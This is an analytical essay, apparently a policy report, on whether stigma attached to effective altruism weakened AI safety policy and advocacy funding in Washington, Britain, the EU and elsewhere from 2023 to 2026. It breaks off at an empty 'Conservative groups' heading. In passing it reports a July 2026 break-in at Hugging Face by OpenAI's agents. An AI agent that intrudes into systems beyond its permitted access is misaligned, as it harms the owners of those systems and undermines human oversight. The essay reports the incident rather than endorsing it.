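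Company leaders encouraged Trump to take credit for the boom. In the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025), Sam Altman, who had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, thanked Trump for being "pro-business" and linked his presidency to the investment. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the White House's desire for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate them.

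Economic dependence explains Britain's behaviour better than the change of American president does, since Peter Kyle openly presented the AI Security Institute's new name as part of a plan for growth. It explains sudden decisions less well, because it built up gradually. It also did not stop senators from voting in July 2025, in the middle of the boom, to let states keep regulating AI.

### Warnings that had not come true

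After the March 2023 pause letter, companies released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. Officials who had taken the warnings seriously could reasonably wonder whether they had overreacted. By 2024, Representative Ted Lieu wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. In August 2025, Sacks argued that humans were still in control of AI (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

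Two years without a disaster were weak evidence against what most AI safety advocates had said. The 2023 statement on extinction gave no date, and Jeff Alstott of RAND had proposed a threshold several times above any existing system because he was worried about later ones. But legislators have many other problems, and they tend to give a danger lower priority when it doesn't seem to arrive, whether or not the warning was sound.

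The lack of visible harm explains why Congress was less interested in 2024, and probably some of the shift in emphasis at Paris. It does little to explain the revocation, because Trump was already promising that within months of the first warnings. Interest in Congress rose sharply after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which supports the idea that visible harm matters to politicians.

### Reputation as a tool of other interests

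To separate these causes from EA stigma, an analyst has to know whether each one is a confounder or acts through a mediator. A confounder is another cause that could have produced the setback and so misled someone into blaming stigma. A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect.

If investors' interests are only a confounder, the diagram has two separate arrows:

investors' interests → attacks on EA

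investors' interests → weaker AI rules

Here the attacks do no work. Investors would have got weaker rules without them, and an observer who sees attacks and weaker rules together may wrongly assume that one caused the other. If stigma is a mediator, there is a single chain:

investors' interests → attacks on EA → officials distrust advocates → weaker AI rules

Investors may have reduced AI safety advocates' influence both directly and by damaging their reputation, in which case industry and stigma both contributed to the setbacks. In an invented example, investors reduce advocates' influence by 20 points, 15 through donations, appointments and lobbying, and 5 by making officials distrust EA. Attributing the whole loss to industry money would miss the 5 points that depended on reputation. But a better reputation might have saved advocates fewer than 5 points, because investors could have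 called them "woke" or soft on China instead.

Some of the same people appear at several points in these diagrams. Sacks is a venture capitalist who attacked EA and helped set AI policy. Issue One says he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies after he sold some better-known holdings. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz and said while in office that the EA lobby had lost credibility. Ron Conway opposed SB 1047 and later supported Leading the Future. According to Roytburg, in November 2025 Sacks used research that listed Sam Bankman-Fried among the main donors behind AI safety groups, which let him link those groups to a convicted fraudster.

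Opponents could have caused a setback by stigmatizing AI safety only if their attacks came before it and changed somebody's mind. White House advisers began attacking EA openly in October 2025, after the revocation, the Paris summit and the renaming of the institutes. Their public attacks could have contributed only to later events, such as the December order against state laws. They may have said similar things in private earlier, but nobody has identified an official who was open to AI safety advocates until hearing about EA from an investor.

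FTX's collapse may also have hurt AI safety in a way that had nothing to do with EA's reputation. Andreessen and other technology leaders have said that they moved away from the Democrats faster after FTX failed, because banks began closing the accounts of cryptocurrency businesses under pressure from regulators. Those leaders then supported Trump and urged him to revoke the AI order:

FTX collapse → pressure on crypto businesses → investors turn to Trump → pressure to revoke the AI order

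If these investors are right, the FTX scandal reduced AI safety's influence even if no official thought less of effective altruists. But they had a reason to exaggerate their grievances, and Zakrzewski and Alemany found no evidence of a broad effort to cut crypto companies off from banks. Andreessen has also attributed his change of side to a snub at Biden's White House in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech's Detractors* (2025). Trump was also promising to revoke the order before these investors publicly backed him.

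### What happened to civil-rights AI policy

Biden's AI order was also meant to protect civil rights. According to Defense One (2024), by July 2024 it had led to guidance on federal agencies' use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. People who promoted such policies were often critics of EA, such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

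Trump also reversed policies that had no link to EA. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, he revoked two orders on racial equity, one of which had directed agencies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Conservatives had long complained that the AI order required technology that "advances equity". Revoking the AI order did not automatically cancel every rule that agencies had already issued, but it removed the White House's support for those rules.

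Frontier safety work did better over the rest of 2025. The American institute kept its tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, while Britain announced that its institute would not focus on bias. If EA stigma had been the main cause of the year's setbacks, work associated with EA should have suffered more than the work of its critics.

The comparison is imperfect because civil-rights advocates also had a reputational problem. Among many Republicans, the word "equity" was as damaging as "effective altruism", and probably more so. Civil-rights policy therefore shows that a hostile president could reverse AI rules even without EA stigma, but the stigma may still have harmed safety advocates.

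### Would the order have survived without the EA link?

A world without EA would lack much of the money and many of the people behind AI safety. If RAND researchers had not helped draft Biden's order, it might have had no reporting rule for Trump to revoke. A fairer test would keep the people, funding and proposals, and remove only the distrust of EA.

Even then, Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order. Keeping it would have meant breaking a campaign promise, preserving one of Biden's best-known technology policies, leaving its equity provisions in force and disappointing investors who had just helped him win. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups defending existing policy kept it 29% of the time when the administration was pushing for change. The order's odds were surely much worse, because Trump could revoke it with a signature, while many of the changes in that study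 needed Congress to act.

The reporting rule might have had a better chance in a separate order. Trump did not revoke all of Biden's AI orders that January. He kept one on building AI data centres, which Biden had signed six days before leaving office, until July. A narrow rule on frontier models, justified by national security and with no mention of equity, would at least have been harder to dismiss as "woke". Safety advocates could have argued for such a rule during the transition if Republicans trusted them, and EA's reputation may have reduced that trust.

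Elon Musk, who was close to Trump throughout the transition, was a possible advocate for AI safety. He had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047. Nobody has reported that he tried to save the reporting rule. Fortune (2025) described Trump's replacement order as consistent with Musk's warnings about "woke AI".

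## Comparison with countries where effective altruism was less of an issue

If EA stigma did serious damage in Washington, AI safety policy should have done better in places where fewer officials held the EA connection against it. Evidence from abroad supports this only slightly. The European Union has binding rules for frontier models, which the US federal government lacks. But Britain, where ministers showed little hostility to EA, promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 and had not introduced one by late 2026.

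### How the comparison works

Economists call this kind of test a difference-in-differences comparison. An analyst measures how much policy changed in a place with strong stigma and in a similar place with weak stigma, then subtracts the second change from the first. The second change is an estimate of how much policy would have changed without the strong stigma.

estimated effect of stigma = change where stigma was strong − change where it was weak

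Suppose that, on an invented 100-point scale, the strength of frontier-safety policy fell from 40 to 15 in the United States and from 30 to 20 in a comparison country.

estimated effect = (15 − 40) − (20 − 30) = −15

The analyst would attribute 15 of America's 25 lost points to stigma and the other 10 to causes shared by both countries. The countries can start at different levels, but the calculation assumes that their policies would have changed by the same amount without the stigma. If a new president who disliked regulation caused the extra 15-point drop, the calculation would still put the effect of stigma at −15, when the true effect was zero. If the comparison country also has some stigma, the calculation measures only the effect of America's additional stigma.

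### Was the stigma weaker abroad?

Effective altruism was no less of an issue in the British press in 2023. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023) began with Bankman-Fried's downfall. The left-wing site Novara Media published it in April, the month Sunak announced his AI taskforce. By October, Politico had tracked the growing influence of EA-linked organisations on AI policy in both Britain and America, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

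Two days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) linked members of the taskforce to EA money. David Krueger, one of its two expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies. Paul Christiano, who faced similar complaints in Washington the following spring, was a director of Ought, which took $5 million from Bankman-Fried's fund in 2022. The article quoted an argument that anyone who had accepted Bankman-Fried's money should feel compelled to return it.

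Attacks also came from the right. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, Orlowski (2023) named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz as the movement's paymasters and concluded that "the weirdos have captured Westminster."

But hostile articles don't prove that officials became distrustful. A spokesperson disputed that EA had influenced the government's AI policy. Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford had told an EA conference in London that June that anyone who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government. Orlowski also quotes an unnamed Whitehall insider who said that questioning the dominant view of AI could end a career. One anonymous source in a polemic is weak evidence, but if the insider was right, sceptics of that view were the ones risking their reputations in Whitehall that year.

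In Brussels, critics objected more to what effective altruists believe than to the scandals. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, complains that longtermists refuse to discount the distant future and so let one worst case crowd out every other goal. It treats the OpenAI board crisis as a sign that fear of superintelligence was spreading among decision-makers, and welcomes the fact that EU regulators had not been swayed. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by countless future lives makes any present harm look trivial. They also object to the spread of effective altruist ideas, staff and money in politics, and neither objection depends on the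 collapse of FTX.

EA ties do not seem to have kept people out of important jobs in Brussels. An early Politico article, summarised by NEWS.am, described the Future of Life Institute's links to EA as a problem for its lobbying on the AI Act, but reported that most people considered its three-person Brussels team effective. More than three years after FTX collapsed, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office had EA links, and that their focus on catastrophe was gaining influence.

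The premise that effective altruism was less of an issue in Britain and the EU therefore holds better for governments than for newspapers. British journalists were at least as ready as American ones to mention FTX, but neither the British government nor the EU seems to have had an official who attacked the movement as David Sacks did in the US government.

### Britain's missing law

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the British government's legislative plans, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of that year. Ministers first planned a narrow bill that would have made companies submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, which advocates very much wanted.

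Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report, says the British government postponed its AI bill to align itself with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, an issue on which the government was in dispute with musicians such as Elton John and Kate Bush. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

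The government's enthusiasm for AI as a source of growth probably mattered too. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. According to the New Statesman (2026), Hassabis later presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution rather than a problem.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said legislation could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. Many critics of EA come from the human-rights tradition, so the committee's report shows support for legislation extended well beyond people worried about extinction.

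The British government was slower to commit. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised stronger cyber defences and a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

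On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also mentions £500 million from the Budget for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. The only bill it promises to pass is on cybersecurity.

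Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributed Burnham's new interest in AI risk to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute. The attack would have alarmed any prime minister, so the letter is better evidence that AI safety's political influence grew. The institute grew out of the taskforce whose EA ties Byline Times had criticised, and three years later its warnings helped set the prime minister's priorities.

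### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, mostly without introductions. It asked them to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation.

According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI had reported 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About one in fourteen MPs had signed. The signatories included the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds and the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists as supporters.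 Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as leading the push.

This is a good record on access for a small organisation. It is weaker evidence of influence on policy, because MPs risked little by signing. Labour MPs could sign without contradicting their party, which had already promised such a law.

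ControlAI's next request was much more demanding: a ban on developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence. It drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the bill defines such a system by its ability to seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support. The government said the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills without government backing rarely become law.

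ControlAI is also a poor test of EA stigma because its leader has criticised the movement. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who then worked at another AI safety organisation, said that effective altruists were too close to the AI companies and had become subservient to them. A legislator could therefore have signed his statement while still distrusting EA.

### Europe's binding rules

The EU went furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, demand information from developers and impose sanctions. More than 40 of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

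These duties are weaker than they might have been. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding obligations during a 36-hour session in December 2023, and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. This was weeks after the OpenAI board crisis, so the timing is consistent with reputational damage having played a part. But the Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blames the technology industry for the changes.

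AI scientists coordinated the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025 after nearly a year of argument. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, while civil society groups thought the companies had too much influence. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) judged that the code could still be vital to governing models with systemic risk.

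The EU did delay other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that one round of talks collapsed over the rules for machinery and medical devices. Negotiators later reached a deal, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

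This delay mostly affected rules on present-day uses of AI, which critics of longtermism such as CEPS had wanted regulators to focus on. The timetable for the frontier-model duties did not change. If EA stigma had shaped European policy, the rules closest to EA's concerns should have been delayed first.

### China and the international meetings

Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of AI, although EA presumably has little presence in Chinese politics. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), a British magazine article, quotes President Xi Jinping as believing that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Dario Amodei. Chinese officials can evidently discuss the risk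 while rejecting an American company's account of it.

China's position mainly shows that a government can worry about frontier AI without an EA-funded network to persuade it. It is a poor measure of advocates' influence, because independent groups cannot lobby the Chinese government as they do in Washington or London.

The international AI summits gave safety less prominence over time, including in their titles. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each host had its own priorities, and a wish to attract investment is a simpler explanation for the change than disapproval of effective altruists. Yoshua Bengio continued to lead the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September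 2026. None of these events placed a binding duty on a company, so they are evidence of influence over the agenda at most.

### What the cases add up to

| Place | EA stigma | Direction of frontier-safety policy | Main local cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Present from 2023; open attacks by White House advisers from October 2025 | Reporting rule adopted, then revoked; voluntary testing kept | Change of president |
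| Britain | Strong in parts of the press in 2023; little sign of it among ministers | Testing institute kept; promised law missing | Hopes for growth, and alignment with Washington |
| European Union | Mostly criticism of longtermist ideas | Binding duties adopted, though weakened in negotiation | An AI law already under discussion; industry lobbying |
| China | Little sign of it | Leaders acknowledge the risk of losing control | State control of technology; rivalry with America |
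| International meetings | Little sign of it | From safety towards investment, then renewed warnings in 2026 | Priorities of each host; AI incidents |

The contrast between the United States and the European Union fits the claim that reputational damage reduced the political influence of AI safety, but Britain counts against it. British ministers worked readily with people from the EA network and still failed to pass the law they had promised. There are too few cases, and too many local causes, to calculate how much of the difference is due to stigma. Studying one more country with an EA scandal and a sympathetic government would help more than any refinement of the method.

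The cases also influence each other. Britain delayed its bill partly to please the Trump administration, which later stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. This could bias the comparison in either direction. If American pressure spread Trump's general dislike of regulation to Britain, subtracting Britain's losses from America's removes part of his effect. If EA stigma in Washington contributed to that pressure, the subtraction also hides some of the damage caused by the stigma.

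Differences in legal tradition also complicate the comparison. The method can adjust for the EU having always regulated more than the United States, but not for the two responding differently to the same event. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, European legislators had been working on an AI law for more than a year and could add duties for general-purpose models to it. Congress had no comparable bill to amend. The EU would therefore probably have moved further than the United States after ChatGPT even if the Sam Bankman-Fried scandal had had no effect in Washington.

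Comparing American states avoids some of these difficulties, since they share a president, a national press and much of their legal tradition. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier-AI laws while Congress passed none, although opponents had attacked EA's role in AI policy more loudly in California than almost anywhere else.

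## Funders' caution and the money for advocacy

The FTX and OpenAI scandals could have reduced AI safety's political influence without changing any official's mind, by making donors afraid to pay for lobbying. Dustin Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, became more cautious after FTX collapsed, partly out of concern for his reputation. But he kept funding AI safety while dropping other causes. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that ran out of money in 2025, seems to have suffered more from donors' doubts about its work and about politics in general than from the scandals.

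The suspected chain has several links:

scandal → cautious donors → less money for advocacy → fewer staff and meetings → less influence

Donors may be cautious for reasons unrelated to the scandals, and when one donor leaves, another may fill the gap. Showing that the scandals reduced funding for advocacy therefore requires evidence that they made donors cautious and that this caution reduced the total money available.

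### The money FTX had promised

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund started in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its whole team resigned as FTX collapsed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. Fortune (2022) reported a $15 million grant to Longview, which advises other donors. The collapse therefore threatened an organisation that could have helped bring in new money.

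Grantees who had already been paid could also have to return the money, since the managers of a bankrupt company can sue to recover what it gave away before it failed. A full estimate of the damage would include both what grantees never received and what they had to return.

These losses left the field more dependent on one couple, though distrust of effective altruism (EA) didn't cause them. Moskovitz later said that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with many funders, and that he became fixated on the lack of others once FTX was gone.

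### Why Moskovitz became more careful

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through the foundation Good Ventures, which Open Philanthropy advises. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and, by default, to stop expanding into new causes. It published no full list of the areas it was leaving, but people in the field identified wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research into whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

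Moskovitz defended the decision in a long public argument with its critics. He said that having FTX as a fellow funder had not protected his reputation, because outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. That remark is close to direct evidence of stigma. He also no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to promote somebody he loathed. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, since controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence.

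Some of his other examples had nothing to do with FTX. In 2019 he made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city resented him because they believed he had supported Boudin, and a public clarification barely helped. He also feared retribution for his national political work, which he said was arguably not part of EA at all. These experiences would have given him good reason to be wary of politics even if FTX had been an honest company.

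Moskovitz's choice of cuts is better evidence of his motives than his statements are. AI safety had attracted much of the hostile press coverage of EA in 2023, so a donor who mainly wanted to escape bad publicity would have cut it early. Moskovitz instead said AI safety deserved more of his limited attention, and the cuts helped free some of it. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, posting as albrgr (2024), said the organisation had revised its priorities to expand its work on global catastrophic risks. When a critic complained that Open Philanthropy gave little to technical AI safety research, Peter Favaloro, who makes those grants, blamed a shortage of qualified grantmakers.

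Moskovitz's caution probably made some people more timid. A critic whose organisation had lost funding described a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz agreed that his decisions had caused one and said he had not intended it.

### Open Philanthropy's approach to political work

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team explained that most of the organization's money for AI risk went to developing talent and basic knowledge, and much less to promoting particular policies. By 2025 its published grants showed support for only one AI safety 501(c)(4), Americans for Responsible Innovation. US tax law lets 501(c)(4) groups lobby far more freely than ordinary charities.

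Apart from fear, tax law could also explain this preference. American donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, and many foundations and workplace donation schemes can't give to these groups.

The reluctance to fund conservatives may have done more harm. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, and Republicans were about to take control of the White House and both houses of Congress. The governance team said it referred such groups to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. It said there was a shortage of promising proposals rather than money. A critic replied that few people would start a conservative group if they knew the field's main donor was reluctant to fund it. If so, Good Ventures had helped to cause the shortage of proposals.

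AI safety advocates badly needed Republican allies in 2025, so a donor's choices could plausibly have reduced their influence in this way. The scandals are a less plausible reason for those choices, since a donor may not want to fund politics he disagrees with. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI work.

Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its money could be a burden, because some organisations might prefer donors without its past or present connections to particular grantees and AI companies. Being associated with Open Philanthropy is a real drawback, though its links to Anthropic may have been as much of a problem as its links to EA.

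### The change of name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the same month that David Sacks blamed EA donors for Americans' distrust of AI. The timing was a coincidence, because its leaders had been considering a new name since at least February. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives three reasons for the change: the organisation now worked with many donors besides Good Ventures, people confused it with better-known organisations, and "Open" no longer suited it because it published less about its work than before.

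The explanation for the new name doesn't mention effective altruism. After critics had named the organisation in hostile articles for two years, it may well have been glad of a new name, and would have had little reason to say so. But it did not try to hide its past. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) took credit for jump-starting the field of AI safety and named Moskovitz and Tuna as its founding partners.

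### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

Volunteers launched the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* said the group would tell policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. Its model bill would have required developers of the most advanced systems to submit to private audits, and would have let a small government office block a release if it found the audit inadequate.

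In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), appealed publicly for donations. He reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, although none of those bills became law. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its staff of ten, and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. It didn't raise enough, and CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the group was winding down.

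Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 several donors had given CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half, and he listed eight funders who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some told him they had found more promising groups to support. Others no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. None of these reasons refers to FTX or EA.

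He thought the movement was spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. In his view, the main danger is that AI companies profit from moving fast while everyone else bears the risk. He believed that researchers already understood this problem fairly well and that another paper wouldn't change what companies do. A law could, but someone would have to persuade Congress to pass it. He estimated that the United States had three people researching AI governance for each one advocating for it, and he thought the ratio should be reversed.

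Other people blamed CAIP itself. A former employee wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members had left early amid disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders said these failings mattered more than any general objection to advocacy. Funders also worried that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue, or use up the little time congressional staff had for it.

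The best argument for a reputational cause came from a government relations professional who replied to the appeal and thought that press coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether this had affected CAIP's funders. Reputational damage is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Politico published its investigations in the autumn of 2023, around the time of the OpenAI crisis, and CAIP found it easy to raise money the following year. The biggest political change between then and 2025 was Trump's return to office, which fits the funders' new doubts about politics much better than the press coverage does.

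Stigma could still have had a delayed effect if donors began to fear old press stories only once a hostile administration might act on them. Private emails among the eight funders could show whether any had this worry.

### How much capacity did advocates lose?

A proper before-and-after comparison would need every grant since about 2020, sorted into research and lobbying. The published figures are much patchier.

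| | Before FTX collapsed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Most of the $260 million that Open Philanthropy had put into AI risk by 2022, judging by its stated priorities | About $16 million to RAND in 2023 alone; about three governance researchers for every advocate in 2025 |
| Direct advocacy | No reliable total | Roughly $20 million a year by 2025; fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the United States |

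The $20 million is the former CAIP employee's best guess, which assumes that the field spends $800 million a year and that 2.5% of it goes to direct advocacy:

$800 million × 2.5% = $20 million

The same estimate allows for total spending of $400 million to $2 billion and a share of 1% to 15%, which together give a range of $4 million to $300 million a year. Figures this rough can't show whether stigma reduced the amount by a few million dollars.

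CAIP's closure noticeably shrank a very small field. Its minimum budget was 8% of the estimated $20 million. Its ten employees were about a sixth of the country's advocates if all of them are counted, although some worked in operations or research. The $10.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in October 2023 would have covered that minimum budget for more than six years.

A similar calculation suggests how much lobbying the Future Fund might have paid for. If it had spent $100 million a year entirely on AI safety, and 2.5% of that on direct advocacy, advocates would have received $2.5 million a year, more than CAIP's whole budget. At $1 billion a year, they would have received $25 million. Both figures are probably too high, because the fund also supported other causes and an honest FTX might have made Bankman-Fried much less money.

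Funders' preference for research had causes besides the scandals. Research is less likely than advocacy to backfire, and it produces reports that funders can assess. The major funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, so their staff may have favoured the kind of work they knew. CAIP and at least one other group began lobbying Congress on AI safety after November 2022, so advocacy seems to have grown from a low base. It might have grown faster without the scandals, but no one has shown that donors moved money out of lobbying because of them.

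Secrecy makes the comparison harder still. Many private donors publish nothing about their giving, and some funders say they may leave political advocacy grants off their public lists. If the scandals made donors more secretive, published records would show a fall in advocacy funding even if donors gave as much as before.

### New donors in 2026

Open Philanthropy had been trying to attract other funders for some time. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) described efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded" and argued that more funders would help build a more effective coalition. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that the organisation had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. That figure is not specific to AI safety, because two of the organisation's largest shared funds were for reducing lead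 poisoning and speeding up economic growth.

A much larger source of money was on its way. Leicht expected many employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich within months, as their companies went public. Many of them care deeply about AI safety and think the government has handled AI badly, so some would probably spend their new wealth on politics.

Leicht worried that donors would have too few places to put their money. Only a handful of safety groups had experienced lobbyists, a super PAC and good contacts in Congress, and most of those followed the same strategy. Donors could give heavily to these few groups or hold back. If money flowed "too narrowly and visibly", he argued, it would energise opponents and make people suspicious of the whole cause. He said that prominent spending by the AI industry had already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

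Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte presented in mid-2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and strengthened the federal testing centre, in exchange for preempting many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the safety provisions. The group had allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defend state laws, and most of those allies would never have accepted such a trade. Leicht feared that other politicians would now be afraid to propose one. He admitted that he liked the draft and that it was very unlikely to pass anyway.

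Political donations can cause a backlash whatever EA's reputation. The $11 million Bankman-Fried spent supporting Carrick Flynn in Oregon put voters off Flynn six months before FTX failed. But critics would have two complaints about the new donors, that many work for AI companies and that some have ties to EA.

Leicht wants donors to support groups with different politics and strategies, including some that can appeal to presidential candidates of both parties. Such groups take time to build. CAIP took 19 months to assemble its team of ten. At that pace, a group started at the end of 2026 would reach the same size in July 2028, after the presidential primaries Leicht hopes to influence.

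## New messengers and coalitions

In 2023 many of the people warning Congress about advanced AI were researchers with ties to effective altruism (EA). By 2026 the warnings also came from former congressmen, Trump supporters, clergy, parents' groups and employees of the AI companies. EA-linked donors helped pay for some of the new groups, and one organisation that had taken their money now publicly disowns EA. But most of the change came after Republicans gained control of both the White House and Congress in 2025, and some of the newcomers had their own reasons to want AI regulation.

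### Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation

Encode started in 2020, two years before FTX collapsed, as a student campaign against biased algorithms. It later co-sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53, its best claim to a policy result. Encode's *Donate* page lists several funders from outside EA, such as the Archewell Foundation and America's Promise Alliance, and two with close ties to EA, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' ordinary staff.

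Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Defense Department official, launched Americans for Responsible Innovation in March 2024 with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $3 million to the group, which ties it financially to EA. Many of its causes are more conventional, such as limits on chip exports, a law against non-consensual deepfakes and better data on AI's effect on jobs, and officials can support all of these without worrying about human extinction. In 2025 it organised petitions and a press conference with state legislators against the moratorium on state AI laws, so it can claim a small share of the credit for the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the measure.

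### Conservative groups

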